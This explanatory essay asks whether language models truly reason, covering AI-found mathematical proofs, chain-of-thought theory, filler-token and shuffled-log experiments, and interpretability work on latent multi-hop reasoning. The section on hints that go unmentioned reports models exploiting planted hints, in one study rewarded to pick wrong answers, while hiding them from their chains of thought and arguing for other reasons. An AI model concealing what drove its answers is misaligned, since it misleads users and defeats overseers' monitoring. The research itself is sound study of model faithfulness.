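Koplow and colleagues tested models on random rules that no model could have seen, but the researchers knew the answers. In 2026, language models also solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew, including some that had been open for decades. A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training data. It is harder to establish whether the models reasoned their way to the proofs. In the three results that are simple enough to describe, the model settled the question with a counterexample.

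### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the grid. If the coordinates are whole numbers, a point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes those 12 neighbours one unit away. With well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement.

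OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

The proof treats grid points as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's construction stays in this number system and uses more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, using an infinite sequence of systems in which each number needs more and more coordinates. The numbers form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting a piece of that lattice onto the plane gives points with the required unit distances.

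Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the proof with their comments. They identify the unlimited growth in coordinates as a new ingredient. Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had missed it because the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives the same bound in every number system, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of them.

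OpenAI gave a general-purpose reasoning model the problem as one of a collection of Erdős's questions, without adding software to search through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in a single run. People improved the write-up with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and outside mathematicians checked the argument by reading it.

### A map that cannot be reversed

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed, so that no two inputs share an output.

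Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July 2026, after a friend had asked about the problem. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply polynomials can confirm this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

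The formula came without an explanation, but mathematicians soon found one. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The result is a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, though, it stays clear after a small change to the cubic which roots belong to which polynomial, so the map can be reversed locally. Tao still calls it a miracle that, under a suitable restriction, the set of these pairs has the same form as ordinary three-dimensional space. We can't tell from the formula alone whether Fable found it this way.

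### An operator with no invariant subspace

In a complex vector space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace. Hilbert space extends ordinary lengths and angles to infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

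The literature did not point clearly to an answer. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators with no nontrivial invariant subspace in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. But in *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces*, Enflo (2023) argued that every operator on a Hilbert space has one. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves the opposite by constructing an operator on a Hilbert space that has none.

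The construction joins finite blocks into larger and larger ones and takes the limit. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Claude read a related construction by OpenAI on 5 November and produced the proof on 14 November. OpenAI's result answered a weaker question, and its construction separated the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. The range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so that method could not settle the full problem. Claude instead coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations.

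An internal research model found the proof while working in Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the proof and helped improve the writing. The company also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### From a new answer to a derived one

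These answers were not in the training data, so the models did not recall them whole, but that doesn't show that the models derived them step by step. A program that printed random formulas would also eventually print a new counterexample, and a checker could pick it out.

The main alternative to reasoning as an explanation is a more plausible version of that program, in which the model recombines known techniques in many attempts and a checker keeps the few that work. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval can take this form. He told Quanta Magazine that a model only needs to absorb enough examples of what steps look like to stitch together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was similarly unimpressed by the Jacobian result. He said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a lot of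 polynomials, and that machines can check them more easily than people can.

If this account is right, the new proofs should consist mostly of old parts, and they largely do. The unit distance proof applies established number theory to geometry, and the invariant subspace paper adapts a construction that was weeks old. In 2026, Claude also raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on a certain line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says the result combines findings from named earlier papers. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* reports that the mathematician Benjamin Antieau afterward told AFP the model had followed an approach others had been developing for years.

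The account also predicts many failures for every success. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show the times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. But that problem drew attention because a model had already solved it, so its success rate is weak evidence about the other problems in the collection.

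However, using known techniques does not rule out reasoning, since human mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they have read about. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, calls the unit distance argument a very "human" proof. Anyone who attributes the proof to imitation has to claim that the model combined the techniques more or less blindly and that the checker supplied the judgment.

### How much can a checker do?

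A checker that grades only finished proofs can make up for a model's errors if the model usually gets each step right, but not if it is guessing. Suppose a proof has 50 steps. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, about one attempt in 200 will pass. If it gets each step right half the time, about one in 10¹⁵ will.

A checker that tests every step as the model writes it is far more powerful. Even the model that is right half the time would then need only about 100 tries in total. But a valid step can still lead nowhere, so something must also choose the direction. Some systems use a checker in this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, so the language model should not get all the credit for its successes.

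The unit distance proof is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Lean played no part in it. If the model discarded bad ideas during the run, it had to tell them from good ones itself, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, separates the lucky part of a discovery from the rest by considering an expert who is given just enough hints to reconstruct the proof. If the hints amount to k bits of information and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. A model that tries many ideas could find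 that combination by luck.

The rival account has the most difficulty explaining t, the work that remains. Sawin thought that even the third hint would probably not reduce the rest to an exercise. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample without success, lists choices that someone would still have to make, such as the size of the primes and of the region that holds the points. He calls the construction intimidating even for a person who knows what is going on. Someone has to work out how the choices affect one another, and a wrong combination gives no improvement on Erdős's grid.

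Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample. A map of that degree would ordinarily have to satisfy about 1,300 equations for its determinant to be constant, and each of its three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. There are far too many polynomials to check without some idea of where to look, even though a machine can check them quickly, as Blumberg points out. A search guided by the right algebraic structure is much more credible, but finding that structure is most of the problem.

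In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea. If models succeeded only with counterexamples, the rival account would be much more plausible. But in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie. By Alpöge's account, described in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This was not a lucky counterexample, though as a collaboration it is weaker evidence about what a model does alone.

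Blind recombination with a checker is therefore a poor explanation of these results. A subtler version is still possible, in which the model takes each step from loosely remembered proofs and fits the steps together well enough that few attempts fail. The unit distance proof shows how hard this is to test. The model used a weaker form of a published technique, so it needed a more delicate argument than the stronger published form would have required. A mathematician who half remembered the literature and worked out the rest might do that, and so might a system that retrieves approximately.

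### What the proofs leave open

A computer-checked proof certifies that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Lean would accept the same file whether a model had derived the argument, copied it, or produced it by chance. A proof can also pass without anyone understanding it. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day, but the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

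Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the question that mathematicians meant to ask. Anthropic acknowledges in its files on the invariant subspace problem that no machine checks this match, so people have to. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space and closed subspaces, and the proof passed three separate checking programs.

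Evidence about the process has to come from elsewhere, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released little of it. All three keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private. Shankar describes the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof as moving quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and becoming methodical once it reached the crucial idea. We would expect this pattern if the model itself was directing the search. However, the public version is only a rewritten summary, and rewriting can remove false starts and make the rest look more orderly. If Shankar was working from the same summary, his description has the same weakness.

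Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it found the bound in the zeta function result. Claude had generated 31 million tokens over two sessions, so any readable explanation leaves out nearly all of them. A model can also give a sensible account of a proof without having found it that way. Even the complete text would show how Claude found the bound only if it were faithful, meaning that it described the computation that produced the answer.

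## Do the written steps produce the answer?

Models usually do better at mathematics when they write a chain of thought, which looks like a record of the model working the problem out. Sometimes the model probably does reach its answer by following those steps. But the improvement alone doesn't show this, because researchers have also improved models' answers with rows of dots and with the working for an unrelated problem. They have also found models using information that the chain of thought never mentions.

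### Why writing steps can help

A transformer's fixed number of layers matters most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the first and third gives ACBDE. Each swap is easy if you know the current order, but that order depends on every earlier swap. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to apply the next swap to the last order it wrote. A model that answers at once has to work through all the swaps within its layers. It can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining those in pairs, so that a thousand swaps take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

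Attention doesn't remove this limit. It lets later tokens use internal results from earlier ones, but only in higher layers. For example, a result from layer 20 is available to layer 21 at later positions, but not to layer 5. A written token, by contrast, goes back in at the first layer, so all the layers can work on it again.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove formal versions of this intuition. One theorem concerns lists of rearrangements of five objects, where the task is to say whether the objects end up back where they started. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve this for lists of every length if it writes one step per rearrangement, but not if it writes no steps. The impossibility result assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that TC⁰ is smaller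 than NC¹. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ contains those that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T logic gates. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the network uses attention to fetch the next gate's inputs, and a later component computes that gate's output. The construction allows different weights for each input length, whereas real models use the same weights for all lengths.

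How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it can write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work this out for an input of n tokens:

- About log n steps add little.
- About n steps let a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking the cups takes such a machine, with 120 states, one for each possible order.
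- If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the first two assumptions.

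These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the five-object problem. The models learned the task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Since the written steps also gave the models more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same intermediate orders without reading them back. These models failed too, so the extra training information doesn't explain the improvement.

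The theory fits practice reasonably well. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. They made little difference to questions that mostly test knowledge, which is unsurprising because looking up a fact takes few steps.

For a long list of swaps, each written step is easy, and guessing the final order is hopeless. This is a counterexample to an argument by Kambhampati, who told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't believe a language model describes its reasoning step by step before solving a problem, since that would be much harder than guessing the solution.

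### What the text might be doing

People who say that a model "reasons in its chain of thought" may mean that writing improves the answer, that the meaning of the text is what improves it, or that the text reports how the model reached the answer. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even in the cups example. A model could write each order of the cups in a private code that it used to work out the next order but that a reader couldn't understand. It could compute the answer before writing anything, then write a correct list of orders that it never used. Or it could list the orders correctly but take its final answer from an answer key in the prompt.

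Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have interfered with the text in several ways.

### Dots in place of steps

The simplest way to interfere with the steps is to replace them with something meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) did this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short numbers and has to say whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the last three numbers add up to 10 in both the first position (7 + 2 + 1) and the second (5 + 2 + 3).

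"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on examples of which half included written sums of pairs and half had dots in place of the sums. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model got every answer right with only dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66% right, close to chance, despite five times as much training. On a simpler puzzle about pairs, accuracy was 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with immediate answers.

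Dots can help because the network computes something at every position, whatever token is there. Different dots' positions can hold the sums of different pairs, and a later layer can check all these sums against the rest of the list. To check that the network was using the dots this way, the researchers froze most of the trained network and gave it fewer dots. Its answers got worse as the number of dots fell.

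Dots help only with work that the network can do in parallel. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Transformers with dots therefore remain in TC⁰, and the dots wouldn't help with a long enough list of cup swaps.

Learning to use dots was also hard. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately. Models trained on more natural written steps, in which each step depended on the last, generally could not transfer what they had learned to dots. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from dots.

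Some newer models answer more accurately when filler, such as a row of dots, comes between the question and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models with no special training on filler, using prompts that contained five examples with filler. On short chains of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Counting "1 2 3 4 5" worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences worked less well. On sums of two remembered facts, DeepSeek improved only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

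The same experiment gives some evidence that written steps are real. When DeepSeek wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value became readable inside the network just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the working, the values were spread across the dots but formed in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. So, at least for this task, the model computes differently with written working than with dots, and the written derivation seems to happen step by step as the text appears.

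Given these experiments, a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that a model uses the content of its chain of thought, because the extra positions might explain the rise. But a model that can use dots may still depend on the meaning of its words when it writes words instead.

### Training on the wrong steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested more directly whether the meaning of the steps matters, by training models on steps taken from other problems. The problems were mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves these by exploring promising cells first, and it can print a log of each cell it adds to its list to explore or finishes with. A program can check this log line by line, which it can't do with a chain of thought in English.

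The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the mazes and their solutions. A second also saw the correct search log before each solution. For a third, they shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of some other maze. All three then had to solve new mazes, some of the same type and some of types missing from training. The table gives the percentage of correct routes:

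| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct logs | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Other mazes' logs | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on the wrong logs never wrote a valid log, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct logs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cave-like mazes as training data, the model trained on wrong logs scored 89.1% on new mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct logs.

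Mixing a small proportion of wrong logs with correct ones made the model less accurate, but accuracy recovered as the proportion rose further. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the logs matters more than correctness. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to rely on logs that are always right, or to ignore the content of logs that are always irrelevant, but does worse when it can't distinguish the two.

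This explanation also limits what the experiment proves. It shows that a transformer can gain from writing before it answers even when the steps are meaningless, but not that the model trained on correct logs made no use of the logs it wrote. Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and training only on irrelevant logs favors a method that doesn't depend on their content.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that, for the model trained on correct logs, 97.7% of correct routes through new mazes of the familiar type came with a fully valid log. The share fell to about half when they trained a model on shorter logs and tested it on mazes that needed longer ones. A correct route after an invalid log suggests that the route did not depend on the log. But one illegal operation in a log of several thousand tokens makes the whole log invalid, so a route could still depend on a log that fails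 the check.

The researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, but that model is still small, and its earlier training on ordinary text makes the comparison less clean. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. A large model has trained on many worked solutions whose steps do bear on the answer, so it is more likely to have learned to use its own written steps than a network trained only on shuffled logs.

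### Taking steps out

Researchers can test whether the steps a large model writes affect its answer by altering those steps. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues did this one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model right after it, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed.

A step could seem unimportant only because earlier steps already contained the same information. The researchers therefore ran each test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered as well. Let s be the step, s′ its altered version, C the earlier steps, C′ their altered version, and y the answer that the model gave after its full chain. The step's score is

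½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ).

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changed the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

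They then deleted steps from finished chains and asked for the answer again. Accuracy largely held when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. A minority of steps therefore affect the answer a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the strong sceptical view that the written steps have no effect on it.

Melanie Mitchell summed up such findings for Quanta Magazine by saying that a lot of the text isn't useful and "you can actually take it out". That is true of a finished chain, but may not be true of one the model is still writing. You can cross out your rough work once you have copied down the result, but you may have needed it to get that result. The score has a similar limitation because it measures a step's effect as soon as the step ends, and a good decision early in a long problem may not make the final answer more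 probable until much later.

A further experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains with the lowest-scoring half removed, so that it learned to write the shorter version from the start. On the competition problems, its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. So about a third of what the model used to write was unnecessary, at least on problems of that difficulty.

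How much the written steps contribute to the answer depends a good deal on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to find when each model's final answer could be read from its internal activations. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could read the answer long before a reader could find it in the text, and the model kept writing. On graduate-level science questions that need several steps, the written steps looked much more like they were helping to produce the answer. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions but only up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

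Boppana and colleagues also found that apparent insights and backtracking occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's internal answer. This is compatible with the decorative checks that Zhao and colleagues found. A change of course is more likely to reflect a real change in the computation than a check that confirms an answer the model already has, which will usually change nothing.

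### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can contain useful steps and still leave out what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in a question and see whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, they know the hint influenced the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions that contained hints. Some hints said a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and others hid the answer in fake metadata. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

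Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would report more in it. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. A separate experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

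The exact percentages vary across models and studies. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1, the model both studies tested, scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the gap is due to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

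The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the standard used. Across all influenced answers, it was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with a second method. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 68.3% and 98.9%. The test also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. When a model's answer is uncertain among four options, changing the prompt will sometimes switch it for another reason, and then there is no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

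Even so, some differences in Young's results are large enough to take seriously. The models acknowledged hints about illicitly obtained answers 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Model size made little difference. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually miss it.

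Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. On questions that require several linked facts, many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models.

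They are right that an omission is not the same as a false report, and a chain that leaves out the professor may still describe real work on the question. The defence is weaker when the hint reversed the answer and the model then gave some other reason for the new one, as Anthropic's specially trained models did. However faithfulness is defined, those chains would mislead a reader about why the model chose its answer.

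Hint tests therefore show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a full account of what produced the answer. They don't show that the steps were useless, because the experimenters chose questions that a model can often answer without writing anything. Anthropic notes this limitation and suggests that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

### When a model needs the steps

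The theory gives some support to that suggestion. If a problem needs more serial steps than the model's layers can perform, the intermediate results have to pass through the written tokens. A model tracking hundreds of cup swaps can't reliably get the final order right while writing about something else, unless that text encodes the intermediate orders.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, and advises against treating it as a story about the model's reasoning (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). A scratchpad can be incomplete and still contain most of what someone needs to follow a long calculation. METR's experiments suggest that a chain of thought may contain enough for developers to monitor models.

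But even if a model needs the text it writes, people may not be able to understand it. The theorems require the tokens to carry information forward, which a private code could do as well as English. William Merrill, who worked on both the theory and the dots, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. Models write readable steps largely because they learned from text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that this training encourages faithful chains of thought.

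The maze experiments show that a model's answers can improve while its written steps get worse. Valmeekam and colleagues further trained the models that had learned from correct logs, rewarding correct routes. The model trained on loop-free mazes kept writing valid logs. The model trained on cave-like mazes improved from 56% to 89% on new mazes of that type, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

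## Do models work through steps they do not write down?

When a model answers a question without writing out its working, any intermediate steps must happen inside its layers, as changes to long lists of numbers. Researchers study these numbers mainly by translating them into words or by altering them to see whether the answer changes. They have found good evidence that models sometimes work out an unwritten intermediate step, and that models often reach an answer without one.

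### Reading the layers and changing them

A transformer normally converts its internal numbers into words only once, after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same conversion early. If h is the list of numbers that the network holds for a token after some middle layer, the lens computes

softmax( W · norm(h) ),

where norm rescales the list, W is the matrix that the network itself uses at the end to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose someone asks about the birth year of Barack's wife and "Michelle" comes out near the top at layer 15. The network has then probably identified her by that point.

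The lens is unreliable in early layers, and Brauer and colleagues, who used it to read the values hidden behind rows of dots, point out that it cannot detect information stored in a form unrelated to the vocabulary. Failing to find a name is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, and even when the lens finds a name, that doesn't show that the network uses it. Successful probes have the same limitation.

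Activation patching, the method behind the swap of Michelle Obama for Laura Bush, tests whether a model uses the information in part of its internal state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies that part from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes, the copied part affected it.

A copied state may contain more than the researcher intended. If it comes from a late layer of a run on "In what year was George's wife born?", it may already contain 1946, Laura Bush's year of birth, and the answer would change without the network looking up the year. It is safer to copy from a sentence that names Laura Bush but contains no question about her. A swap that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

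Patching can also succeed only partly. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, with 100 dots before the answer. They then replaced the internal states at the dots with those from a sum that used a different fact and the same number. On average, the other sum's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. The states at the dots therefore affected the answer but did not fully determine it.

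### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered both steps of a two-hop question correctly when asked separately, but got the combined question wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose separate steps it gets right. A model that answers both steps correctly for 100 questions, and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, has a gap of 40%.

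In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. The gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has about 400 times as many parameters, but it did not shrink between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Writing steps helped more. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

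*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which three models with between one and two billion parameters could recall nearly every fact behind 20 two-hop questions but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that was only guessing a plausible capital would be unlikely to name a country, so the mistake suggests that the model had completed the first hop.

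### Right answers without a middle step

Models' correct answers need as much scrutiny as their wrong ones. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but Johansson is American, and many texts mention her and her country together. A model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born.

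Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose first-mentioned name and answer might have appeared together in the training text. According to Pan and colleagues, removing such shortcuts cut the models' accuracy by nearly a factor of three. The same research found that models built an internal representation of the bridge entity when they answered by implicit reasoning, but not when they relied on a shortcut.

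Training text is difficult to search because it is enormous and developers rarely publish it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the model's behaviour instead. For a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model completed either one with "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question, since the model could reach the answer without all the information. This check is easy to run on tens of thousands of questions, but it would miss cases where the model had memorised the complete sentence.

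Some correct answers show no sign of a middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using only questions it got right. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite became readable first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became readable. Most answers clearly either showed a middle step or did not, and the two kinds of processing differed little in accuracy.

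They suggest this is because, for some tasks, roughly the same shift in the network's numerical space leads from every input to its answer, so the network can skip the middle step. Tasks that fitted this pattern more closely showed weaker traces of a middle step. This is close to the answering by association described for the Obamas, but here a second reading method and experiments that changed the internal states agreed with the logit lens.

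### Hopping too late

If there is a middle step, the network has to complete it early enough to use the result. Biran and colleagues tested this on six models with a method called Patchscopes, which combines reading and patching. They copied the state at one word into a certain position in a separate prompt and had the model describe what was there. If the model describes John Lennon when given the state at "Imagine", that state probably contains information about him.

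In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (the equivalent of John Lennon in each question) first became readable at around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at around layer 14. When the model knew both facts but answered wrongly, the bridge entity first became readable later, at around layer 12. Blocking attention in the middle layers between the position where the bridge entity was readable and the end of the prompt often changed the answer, so information was probably passing from the first position to the second.

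We would expect this order if the model looks up Lennon and then his wife. But Patchscopes found the bridge entity at that word in only 46% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, and in 49% to 75% of the other models'. The model may have skipped the middle step in some of the remaining answers, and Patchscopes may have missed it in others. Patchscopes can also detect an entity that the model had not yet looked up, because the copied state passes through more layers before the model describes it, and those layers might do some of the looking up.

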